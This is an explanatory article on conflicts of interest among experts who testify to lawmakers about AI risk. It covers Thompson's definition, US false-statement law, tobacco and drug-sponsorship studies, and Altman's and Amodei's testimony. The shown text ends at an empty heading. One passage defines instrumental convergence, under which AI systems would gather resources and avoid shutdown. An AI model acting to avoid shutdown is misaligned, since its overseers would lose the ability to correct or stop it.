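# Conflicts of interest in expert testimony on AI risk

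## What counts as a conflict of interest when experts advise lawmakers on AI risk

Expert testimony on AI risk is the advice that researchers, company executives, investors, former employees and campaigners give lawmakers about the harm artificial intelligence could do. Their claims range from fraud and cyberattacks to extinction warnings, which say that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. Many of these people have a stake in whether lawmakers believe them, because it affects their finances, their careers or the success of a cause they support. An interested witness is anyone with such a stake who makes a claim about AI risk to policymakers, under oath or not.

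Lawmakers cannot easily do without such witnesses. Frontier models, the most capable AI systems, come from a small number of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Staff at these companies can examine a model before its release and read the internal test results, while outsiders mostly see what the company chooses to publish. The people with first-hand knowledge therefore tend to be those the developers pay or used to pay. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, officials from four developers testified under oath, and the researchers who warned of catastrophe had worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

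Expertise on AI risk in general is spread more widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. Among the panellists whose type of employer was listed, 102 worked at universities and only 9 at frontier AI companies. A legislature could fill a hearing with university experts, none of them employed by a developer. Most of them, however, would know unreleased systems only at second hand, and a university post does not rule out a conflict of interest.

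### Thompson's definition

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave the standard definition of a conflict of interest in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. He describes it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. For someone who advises a legislature on AI, it is accurate advice. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

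In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) describes a conflict of interest as "not an occurrence but a set of circumstances". A doctor with shares in a drug company has a conflict when she prescribes its drug, even if she would have prescribed it anyway. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter that builds on Thompson's work, concludes that the term is a judgement about the situation and not about the person in it. Calling an AI researcher conflicted is therefore not an accusation of lying, or even of error.

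Professionals often object that they would never let money sway them. Thompson replied that outsiders cannot establish motives, that trying to would be intrusive, and that decision makers do not always know their own motives. Others say the public should judge the decision and ignore the interests behind it. Thompson answered that the people who depend on a decision often cannot assess it, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This second reply is unusually strong for extinction warnings, because nobody would be left to confirm that a warning had been correct.

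Thompson had earlier taken a stricter view in *The Paradoxes of Political Ethics*, a 1991 speech to US government ethics officers. He argued that when an official accepts favours from an interested group, citizens may justifiably believe that the favours influenced the official, and may act on that belief. This works for gifts, which an official can refuse, but it works badly for technical advice, because a lawmaker who assumed that payment had corrupted every expert would discard most of the first-hand knowledge about frontier models.

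In Thompson's later account, a conflict is more severe the more likely the secondary interest is to sway judgement and the more harm would follow. The likelihood rises with the size of the gain relative to usual earnings in the profession, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's discretion. The harm is greater when the decision affects more people, and less when independent reviewers can correct it. By these criteria, a developer's employee with a large shareholding has a severe conflict when estimating the chance of catastrophe. The employment is a continuing tie, the consequences reach everyone, and the employee has almost total discretion because there is no agreed method for making the estimate. He nonetheless thought some conflicts worth accepting. The person who discovered a treatment and holds its patent may have to help design the trial for the results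 to be valid, and lawmakers may need a developer's engineers for much the same reason.

The definition may not fit every witness. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy treat conflicts of interest as a problem for people who must make expert judgements on behalf of others. A chief executive who asks a committee for lighter rules is an advocate for his company, and the committee knows it. If a senator then asks him how likely the technology is to cause mass death, she depends on his judgement because she can't form her own. He can switch between advocate and expert within a few minutes without anyone pointing out the change.

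### How a stake distorts a risk claim

The simplest way a stake can distort testimony is by leading a witness to lie. For example, a policy director might read a test report showing that a model helped a tester plan a biological attack, then tell a committee that no such report exists. Yampolskiy, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), drew a parallel with oil companies, which he accused of rejecting public concern about climate change "despite knowing better". The comparison is limited because a witness can lie only about what he knows, and nobody knows the probability that AI will cause extinction. Lies are therefore more likely to concern test results, incidents and company plans than long-range forecasts.

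Experts engaged in motivated reasoning can sincerely believe what they say. A safety researcher whose shares will rise in value if a model ships on time may conclude from an ambiguous test that the model is safe. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* describes unintentional bias as potentially a more serious threat than misconduct, because biased researchers do not know that their behaviour has changed. According to the National Academies, even small gifts may influence decisions, and the recipient may be unaware of it. Such bias can easily affect judgments about AI risk because the evidence is often ambiguous. It can also make experts more alarmed. Someone who resigned from a developer in protest has a reason to see the next ambiguous incident as proof that the resignation was right.

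Selection can mislead lawmakers even if every witness is honest and unbiased. If employees who think a company is reckless resign, most of those left to testify for it will think it is careful.

Selection begins with who becomes an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 63% of AI experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. In the same survey, 58% did not know the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems whose work humans cannot easily check. Experts who were familiar with such concepts tended to perceive more risk. The paper suggests that scepticism may stem more from ignorance of the literature than from disagreement with it, but the same correlation would appear if worried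 people were more likely to read that literature. Similarly, nearly 99% of the Delphi panel's members had at least two years of professional work on AI risk, a sensible requirement that also favours people who thought the subject worth a career.

The choice of whom to invite also narrows the range of views lawmakers hear. In the US Congress the majority party largely controls hearings, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that House Democrats who wanted AI chief executives under oath depended on the Republican Speaker. The choice of witnesses can also set the tone before a hearing begins. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes a March 2026 hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help", at which industry witnesses presented AI as a way to fill labour shortages and save lives. The New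 York council, by contrast, heard from three former insiders who wanted developers to change course. Cross-examination cannot correct this distortion, because the people who hold the missing views are not there to present them.

### Financial, career and ideological stakes

Financial stakes include salaries, shares, consulting fees and donations. Career stakes include promotion, recognition, research funding and future jobs. An ideological stake is a commitment to a cause or theory that would suffer if the opposite claim prevailed, such as the belief that governments should stay out of technology or that humanity must stop building ever more capable AI.

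Conflict of interest rules concentrate on money. Thompson gives a practical reason for this, which is that money is easier to measure than other interests, and so easier to regulate fairly, though it is not more corrupting. How far the concept extends beyond money is disputed. Bero and Grundy argue that a personal interest in a topic is part of being a researcher and is not in itself a conflict. Some medical bodies disagree. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* reports that the AAFP, whose manual for writing clinical guidelines it covers, includes "intellectual interests" among secondary interests.

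For AI risk, Bero and Grundy make the stronger argument that belief alone is not a conflict of interest. A researcher who thinks AI will probably end humanity, and tells a committee so, is giving the judgement the committee asked for. If the committee discounted her claim because she believes it, it would have to discount every sincere witness. She does have a conflict if she would lose something by changing her mind, for example her followers, her funders or her post at a campaign group. She then has a career or financial stake in her belief, which clearly fits Thompson's definition.

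The same occupation can pull a speaker in either direction:

| Speaker | Stakes that favour alarm | Stakes that favour reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's chief executive | A dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, which may attract investors; strict rules may burden smaller rivals more | Light rules allow faster releases and reduce legal liability |
| Investor | Holdings in security firms gain from fear; holdings in large developers gain if rules keep newcomers out | Holdings in developers and chipmakers lose value if rules slow the industry |
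| Academic | Grants and attention for work on dangers; a reputation tied to a theory of catastrophe | Consulting fees and start-up shares; a reputation tied to the view that such fears are fanciful |
| Former employee | Public standing as a whistleblower; a wish to justify leaving | Retained shares; hope of another job in the industry |
| Advocacy group | Donors who respond to danger; a mission to restrain AI | Industry donors; a commitment to free markets |

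Many writers on the subject expect industry to play down AI risk. Yampolskiy called the developers' conflict "unquestionable", citing their livelihoods and fear of legal liability. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case from the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, industries that promoted biased science to cast doubt on risks and delay regulation. But some developers' chief executives have warned of severe risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk of xAI spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction", as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) recounts. These statements don't settle whether developers have a stronger interest in warning lawmakers or reassuring them. A chief executive can warn about AI in general while opposing a particular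 rule, and the AP found it unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

Advocacy groups disagree just as much about AI regulation. At a House hearing in May 2025, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute warned that costly regulation would destroy a technological revolution, while Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, said the industry had already "fooled us once", according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on "AI Regulation"*.

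Experts labelled "academic" may also have commercial ties. The acknowledgements of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), a paper that calls for stronger safeguards, list authors who also held company posts, including the chief technology officer of the self-driving firm Mobileye and a co-founder of the robotics company Covariant who was also a partner in a venture fund. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) had seventeen authors, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* alleges that five of them had for-profit affiliations they did not disclose in the paper.

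### Channels of testimony and penalties for falsehood

The two main US federal statutes against false statements to Congress are sections 1621 and 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code. Section 1621, the perjury statute, applies to anyone who takes an oath authorised by federal law and then wilfully states something material that they do not believe. It also covers written declarations made under penalty of perjury. Section 1001, which requires no oath, applies to anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* explains that each offence normally carries up to five years in prison, and that a statement can be material even if it misled nobody.

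Section 1001 has a narrower scope in Congress than in executive agencies. Apart from administrative matters such as procurement and financial disclosure forms, it covers only investigations and reviews under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. The Department of Justice's *1996 Amendments to 18 U.S.C. § 1001* attributes this limit partly to a wish to protect the free flow of constituents' submissions. Liability therefore varies with the channel:

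- Sworn hearings, public or private, expose a witness to prosecution for perjury. Section 1001 applies as well if the hearing forms part of a congressional investigation or review.
- Written testimony falls under the perjury statute if the author swears to it or signs it under penalty of perjury. Otherwise only section 1001 can apply. Written questions from individual members are a weaker tool: a reply is unsworn unless the company chooses otherwise, and members who write on their own account may lack the committee authority that section 1001 requires.
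- Closed briefings can fall under section 1001 when a committee holds them as part of an investigation, because the statute requires neither an oath nor an audience. Social contact is another matter. The AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI* mentions a private dinner between OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and lawmakers, an occasion with no oath and no evident investigation.
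- Open letters and essays to lawmakers ordinarily carry no penalty under either statute, however false their claims about risk.

State and local hearings come under different rules. The federal perjury statute applies only to oaths that federal law authorises, so lying under oath before the New York City Council would fall under New York's own perjury law.

Even the strictest channel offers little protection against a misleading forecast. Prosecutors must show that the witness knew the statement was false or did not believe it. Deliberately ignoring the likelihood that a statement is false can satisfy section 1001, but honest bias cannot. A claim that AI has a one in four chance of ending badly cannot be checked against any fact, so prosecutors would have to prove that the witness did not believe it. The perjury statute's traditional two-witness rule makes that harder. An answer to a fundamentally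 ambiguous question also cannot support a false-statement conviction under section 1001.

An expert runs even less legal risk by not mentioning a stake. Concealing a fact is a crime under section 1001 only if the person had a legal duty to disclose it. An expert who tells a committee that frontier models are safe, without mentioning shares in the company that builds them, therefore doesn't commit this offence unless a rule required the expert to disclose the shares.

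## What financial ties do to experts' conclusions in tobacco, medicine and AI research

A conflict of interest gives an expert a reason to favor one side, but it does not show that the expert did. To find out how often experts favor the side they have ties to, researchers compare the conclusions that people with and without industry ties reach on the same question. They have done this mainly for tobacco and medicine, where there are enough studies to count.

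### Reviews of passive smoking

Policymakers often rely on review articles, which summarise the research on a question. In a 1998 study in the medical journal JAMA, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995, to find what distinguished those that concluded it was harmless. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry affiliations, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) did, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. Three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose their sources of funding.

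Barnes and Bero also ran a regression, which estimates the influence of one factor while holding others constant. Bero recounts in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that a review's methodological quality, peer review status, diseases covered and year of publication did not predict its conclusion, but industry sponsorship did, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

That number is a ratio of odds. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, so they are 29 to 2 for the affiliated reviews and 10 to 65 for the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives about 94, which the regression adjusts to 88.4. Affiliated reviews were about seven times as likely to find no harm (94% against 13%), though the BMJ reported that they were "88 times more likely" to do so. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, largely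 because only two affiliated reviews went against the industry.

The comparison cannot show that money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm. Internal documents suggest that they looked for useful scientists. In 1978 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, a tobacco company, wrote that industry research had included projects designed to find scientists who might serve as witnesses in lawsuits "or in a legislative forum". The Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies founded in 1988, funded six investigators who testified at government hearings, and Bero reports that all their statements supported the industry's position. Whether the Center had persuaded these investigators or picked them, their agreement gave officials weaker evidence than six independent opinions would have.

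Bero had a stake too, because grants from the American Cancer Society and a Californian research programme on tobacco-related disease supported her work. She writes that public health groups are likely to emphasise harm. But she counted published articles, which a sceptic can reread. The affiliated reviews were also wrong, since the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had both concluded by 1986 that second-hand smoke causes disease.

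### Drug and device studies

The effect is much smaller in medicine, where a broader comparison is possible. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, published the main review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. It covers 75 papers, each of which compared studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. The review reports the differences as risk ratios, where a ratio of 1 means no difference. If half of independent studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of company-sponsored studies did.

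| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

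Company-sponsored studies were no worse than others at assigning patients to treatments or following them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients or assessors from knowing who received which treatment). The reviewers concluded that standard checks on study quality could not explain the industry bias they found. Barnes and Bero had found much the same in tobacco, where a review's quality score did not predict its conclusion. A legislator who asks only whether a study was well conducted would therefore miss the effect.

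Companies may pay mainly for trials of products that earlier research has shown to be promising, which would explain some of their more favourable results without any bias. This funding pattern would not explain why the conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched the results less often than in other studies, although that finding comes from only six papers.

The evidence on harms is much weaker than the evidence on efficacy. It comes from four papers, Cochrane rated it very low quality, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction. This matters for AI because testimony on AI risk is mostly about harm. The tobacco reviews dealt with harm directly, but tobacco companies were running a deliberate campaign to deny it, so a sevenfold difference is probably much larger than we should expect in other fields.

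### How bias arises without faked data

A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in a ventilation study that the Center for Indoor Air Research had funded and that witnesses had already cited before numerous government agencies. But a sponsor can usually get a helpful conclusion from accurate data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways technology companies can do this, most of them familiar from older industries.

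The first choice is what to study. About 70% of the Center's peer-reviewed projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Each project could be sound and still help give the impression that smoke was a minor problem. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The link is real, but focusing on it draws attention away from sugar.

A sponsor can also choose to test its product against something that makes the product look good. A new drug looks better beside a placebo, or a weak dose of its rival, than beside the best available treatment. AI developers face the same choice in safety tests. When a developer tests whether its model helps novices plan a biological attack, the model will tend to look less dangerous if the control group can use a search engine than if the group has no help. Both designs are defensible, and a witness could truthfully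 report the result of either.

Statistical standards also leave room for bias. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as large, is below 0.05. Meta's researchers used a looser threshold of 0.10 in one study of the platform's benefits for well-being. In a study of the 2020 US election by Meta and academic researchers, people who stayed off the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. The correction was good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the company's research on benefits did not meet as strict a standard. Under the 0.10 threshold, the corrected result would have counted as significant.

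The sponsor also decides what to publish. A German laboratory owned by Philip Morris did not publish its finding that the smoke from a burning cigarette's tip is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they know of no published Facebook research on measures against hate speech that failed or made things worse, although the company has very likely tried such measures. An outsider who reads only about the successes will overestimate how well the company controls hate speech.

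Sponsors can influence a whole field without influencing any individual scientist. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". A company funds researchers whose methods already tend to favour its products, and the money helps them publish more and rise to senior positions without the company interfering in their work. Similarly, pharmaceutical companies backed scientists whose methods tended to find drugs for irregular heartbeats safe and effective, and every one of those scientists could have been honest. This matters to a legislature because the most prominent expert on a subject may owe that prominence partly to having held a view that suited sponsors.

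An industry can also lobby to raise the standard of proof. In Europe, Philip Morris promoted rules under which officials would have disregarded any relative risk below 2.0. Such rules would have excluded a major European study that found living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%, a relative risk of 1.16. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* presents quotations about the need for more evidence and invites readers to guess which came from recent commentators on AI and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The quotations are strikingly similar, but this proves little, because an honest scientist who thinks the evidence is thin would use the same words. A better test is whether the speaker demands equally strong evidence for claims about AI's benefits.

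### Assigned roles in the laboratory

Comparisons of published work can't easily separate the influence of money from the selection of people who already agreed with the sponsor, but experiments can, because researchers can give people a stake at random. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their co-authors ran such an experiment with a simulated lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, in which the plaintiff sought $100,000 in damages. Students worked in pairs, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and predicted what a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Good guesses earned them money or points towards a grade.

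Participants' roles still affected their predictions. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in the early experiments, plaintiffs expected an award almost twice as large as defendants did. In the paper's own experiment, with business students, the average gap between the two sides was $21,783 when nobody intervened, on a case for which the judge had awarded $30,560. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports a similar self-serving bias in what people consider fair, and traces it to selective evaluation of information.

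The participants in the classroom exercise had not chosen their sides, and they had very little at stake, for only a few minutes. If a role in such an exercise can change how someone reads a file, then years on an AI developer's payroll, or at an organisation that exists to warn about AI, could plausibly do the same.

Warning people about the bias did not help. Students who learned of it expected the other side to show it and seemed to think that they themselves were immune. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the gap in predictions from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle within half an hour fell from 35% to 4%. The number of pairs was small (26 without the exercise and 23 with it), but the result suggests that a committee may learn more by asking a witness for the best evidence against her own estimate than by asking whether she is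 biased.

Experience may not remove the bias either. Babcock and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that experienced teachers' contract negotiators and trial lawyers can show it. Stark and Milyavsky cite previous research that found lawyers and law students prone to overconfidence and to self-serving judgements of fairness when they act for a client. People who speak for someone else's interests can therefore adopt those interests themselves.

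The experiments still differ from testimony in two ways. The students knew they were on one side of a dispute, whereas a scientist who advises a committee may not think she is on any side. The lawsuit also had a known answer, the judge's award, so researchers could tell whether each prediction was too high or too low.

### Industry ties in AI research

Researchers have documented the ties between AI research and industry much more thoroughly than the effects of those ties on conclusions. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced today's chatbots. They found that 27.65% had at least one author with an industry affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third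 in 2024. At EMNLP, one of the field's leading conferences, it was 35% over the whole period, compared with 18% at workshops.

About nine in ten of the 16,226 papers with an industry author also had an author from outside industry, and the other 1,574 came entirely from industry. One reason for these collaborations, according to Bosten and Kleinberg, is that university researchers often need data and computing power that only companies can supply. When they wrote, the main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics, did not require authors to submit a conflict of interest statement. Bosten and Kleinberg propose a simple declaration or checkbox at submission.

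Their count treats any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, which is cruder than Thompson's approach. A company linguist who writes about Finnish grammar, for example, has little to gain from the result. The count also misses academics who own shares in a developer, consult for one or hope to work for one. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) partly fills this gap by combining authors' affiliations with the funding statements in their acknowledgements. As its title indicates, papers funded by large technology companies are cited more than others. This makes the funding more important for policy, because legislative staff looking for leading experts are likely to find heavily cited ones.

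Funding statements are incomplete. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand recipients of the company's funding or fellowships, while a search of a large publications database returned only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta as a funder. Because one recipient may write several papers and another none, the gap does not measure how many people failed to disclose. The researchers also found authors who disclosed industry funding but declared no competing interests in the same paper. They attributed this to the norms of the field, not to deliberate concealment.

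None of these works tests whether researchers with industry ties reach different conclusions about AI risk than researchers without them. Bosten and Kleinberg leave the effect on findings to future work, Bak-Coleman and colleagues draw their technology examples mostly from social media, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* relies on historical comparison and on authors' undisclosed ties. None gives a figure comparable to the 94% and 13% in the tobacco reviews or Cochrane's 1.27, so anyone who tells a committee that industry money makes AI experts a certain percentage more reassuring is taking that number from another field.

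Such a study would be feasible. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest two designs. One compares the topics and language of papers with and without industry authors, and the other compares individual researchers' work before and after they join a company. The second is better at separating influence from selection, although a researcher may join a company because her views have already changed. Sample size is also an obstacle, since the Delphi panel on AI risk described earlier had only a handful of members at frontier AI companies. A comparison on that scale could detect a difference as large as the one in the tobacco reviews, but it would very probably miss one as small as Cochrane found in medicine.

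### Limits of the comparison with AI risk

The tobacco and drug studies measured a bias whose direction was clear in advance. A cigarette company gained only if people believed smoke was harmless, and a drug company gains if doctors believe its product works, but an AI developer may gain from either reassurance or alarm. If half the industry's experts exaggerated the danger and half played it down, a study comparing them with independent experts might find no average difference, even though every one of them was biased. A useful study would have to record which conclusions each expert's financial ties reward.

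Independent experts are also harder to find in AI than in tobacco or medicine. Barnes and Bero could compare industry-affiliated reviews with 75 others, and Cochrane's reviewers had many trials with other sponsors. In AI, many academics depend on companies for computing power and data, and some prominent outsiders have their own stake because they hold paid posts at groups that campaign on AI risk.

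Much of what is known about the tobacco industry comes from lawsuits that forced companies to release millions of internal documents, which allowed researchers to compare what executives knew with what they had said in public. Bero notes that researchers lack this kind of insight into most corporate sectors. Without such documents, an outside researcher may see that a company's experts are reassuring but has little way to tell whether they have left anything out.

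A more basic problem with extinction forecasts is that they cannot be checked the way findings about tobacco and drugs can. Epidemiologists could eventually count lung cancers among non-smokers, and researchers with no interest in the result can repeat a drug trial. But even humanity's survival would not show whether a witness who put the risk at 10% or one who put it at 0.1% had been right. A study of bias could show that experts with different ties give different estimates, but not which group was closer to the truth.

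Many other claims about AI risk can be checked. If a witness says that a model cannot find serious software flaws, or that a company's safeguards stop users from getting help with weapons, independent testers can try to prove her wrong. The evidence from medicine is a reasonable guide for such claims, including the finding that well-conducted studies can still favour their sponsors. Forecasts of catastrophe leave the expert far more discretion than a clinical trial does, so a financial stake may distort them more. The contrast between the tobacco reviews and the drug studies is consistent with this, but the two industries behaved too differently for it to settle the matter.

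## What AI company leaders have told lawmakers, and what they stood to gain

Nobody has measured how far AI experts' ties affect their conclusions about risk, so the closest evidence is the public record of individual witnesses. Chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have advised governments repeatedly since 2023, while their companies have raised billions of dollars and become direct competitors. If their stakes shaped what they said about risk, their claims should have changed as those stakes changed.

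The table lists their main appearances and a New York hearing at which employees spoke for four developers. It also includes three essays, which are not sworn testimony, because Amodei and Altman used them to tell lawmakers and rivals what to do.

| Date and forum | Speaker | Risk claim | Policy asked for | Speaker's stake at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Altman | Powerful AI could do serious harm if left unregulated | A federal agency to license and audit the riskiest models | Chief executive of a company with billions in new money from Microsoft; no shares held directly |
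| 25 July 2023, same subcommittee | Amodei | Within two to three years, AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks | Testing and auditing of new models; a secure supply of chips | Chief executive and co-founder of a two-year-old rival to OpenAI |
| 8 May 2025, Senate Commerce Committee | Altman | China is not far behind; little about AI's own dangers | Rules that do not slow US companies; more data centres and energy | A restructuring meant to help OpenAI raise capital |
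| September 2026, essay and UN Security Council | Amodei (both), Altman (UN) | AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it | In Amodei's essay: outside evaluators inside companies, and a coordinated slowdown | Anthropic was about two months from selling shares to the public |
| 5 October 2026, New York City Council | Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Catastrophe would be unacceptable; no estimate of its probability | "Smart regulation" (Anthropic); a federal framework (Google) | Jobs at companies that ten proposed city bills could affect |
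| 30 November 2026, essay | Amodei | Safety work needs time to catch up with capabilities | Government power to block unsafe models; a waiting period before AI helps build its successor | Head of a company whose shares had traded for eleven days |
| 30 November 2026, essay | Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | AI far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control | Shared standards tied to capability thresholds | OpenAI had paused work on its best models without knowing whether rivals held to similar standards |

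### Altman's request for licences in 2023

When Altman first testified, ChatGPT was six months old and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had been out for two. He proposed a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, particularly those whose capabilities could pose significant risks, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*

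Altman was much calmer about the products OpenAI already sold. In his written testimony, which Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces, he said that their benefits "vastly outweigh the risks". He wrote that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that the company prohibits, and was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer them. OpenAI produced these figures itself and chose its own older model as the comparison. The figures did not show how GPT-4 compared with a competitor's model, or how easily a determined user could get round the refusals.

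Altman warned about future systems and offered reassurance about current ones on the same day. That combination suited OpenAI, which had a product to sell and a reputation for foresight to protect. The view was also reasonable in May 2023. Amodei, his competitor, later wrote that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents in the world.

Altman also wrote in his testimony that a charity controlled OpenAI's business, that legal commitments capped the profits of investors and employees, and that most of the directors were independent and owned no share of the company. Microsoft had announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that January but had no seat on the board.

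### Altman's equity in OpenAI

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing, and Altman answered that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked if he made a lot of money. Altman, who was under oath, said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI.

Altman did have an indirect interest in OpenAI. Before he joined the company full time, he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in young companies, and one of its funds had made a small investment in OpenAI. In 2023, OpenAI stated on its web page about its structure that Altman held no equity directly and that this fund was his only interest. The stake was passive, since the fund owned the shares and decided when to sell them. People with a share in the fund receive part of the proceeds, so Altman stood to gain a little if OpenAI's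 value rose.

The stake came up again in 2026, when Altman was challenged over it at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded the company and later started a competitor, accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. Altman gave evidence on 12 May. KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* describes how Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to undermine Altman's credibility. Asked whether he was trustworthy, Altman said "I believe so". Asked whether he always told the truth, he replied: "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." Both questions were about his honesty in general.

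Altman's answer to Kennedy was accurate if "equity" means shares in one's own name and misleading if it means any financial interest in the company's value. That ambiguity would make a false-statement case very hard to bring. The answer matters more as an example of how narrowly a witness can describe a stake. Kennedy wanted to know whether Altman was getting rich from the technology he was asking Congress to regulate, and Altman could have answered fully by adding one clause about the fund.

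Running OpenAI probably gave Altman a larger stake in the company than the fund did. By Thompson's criteria, a small holding creates a mild conflict, whereas running the company is a close and continuing tie. Altman's standing, influence and future earnings all depended on OpenAI's success, whether or not he held shares. A committee that assumed he had no stake because he had no equity would have made a bigger mistake than one that overlooked Y Combinator.

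### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

Ten weeks later Amodei made a more specific claim to the same subcommittee. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks or online, and that AI tools could already fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that they would fill in the rest within two to three years. He asked for a regime to test and audit powerful new models, and for better security in the supply of chips and other AI technology.

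The forecast was unusual because it named a capability and a period, so outside testers could examine it in 2025 and 2026, unlike a forecast of extinction. It suited Anthropic in some ways, because the company presented itself as the careful developer and compulsory testing would have favoured a company that already tested. It also harmed Anthropic in some ways, since a company gains little from telling senators that products like its own might help someone start an epidemic.

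In a September 2026 essay, Amodei linked to this testimony as an example of Anthropic's support for "well-considered regulation". He said this support had led people to accuse the company of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to serve the industry they govern).

### Altman's return in 2025

Altman's next appearance in Congress, before the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, was mainly about competition with China. He told Senator Ted Cruz that the US lead was "not a huge amount of time", and that keeping it would require "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He asked for more chips, data, energy and supercomputers. Goldman found that references to AI safety were notably absent from Altman's testimony, compared with dozens in 2023.

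OpenAI's needs had since changed. Altman defended a plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, on the grounds that this would let it raise the capital it needed. The day before the hearing, OpenAI announced an international expansion of Stargate, its data-centre project. About half the staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the previous summer, and nearly a fifth of the company now worked in sales.

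The hearing itself explains part of the contrast. The senators had called it to discuss the race with China, and the other witnesses came from Microsoft and two hardware and computing suppliers, AMD and CoreWeave. Altman's answers depended on what the senators asked, but he also submitted a prepared statement, in which he could have repeated his earlier warnings.

### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

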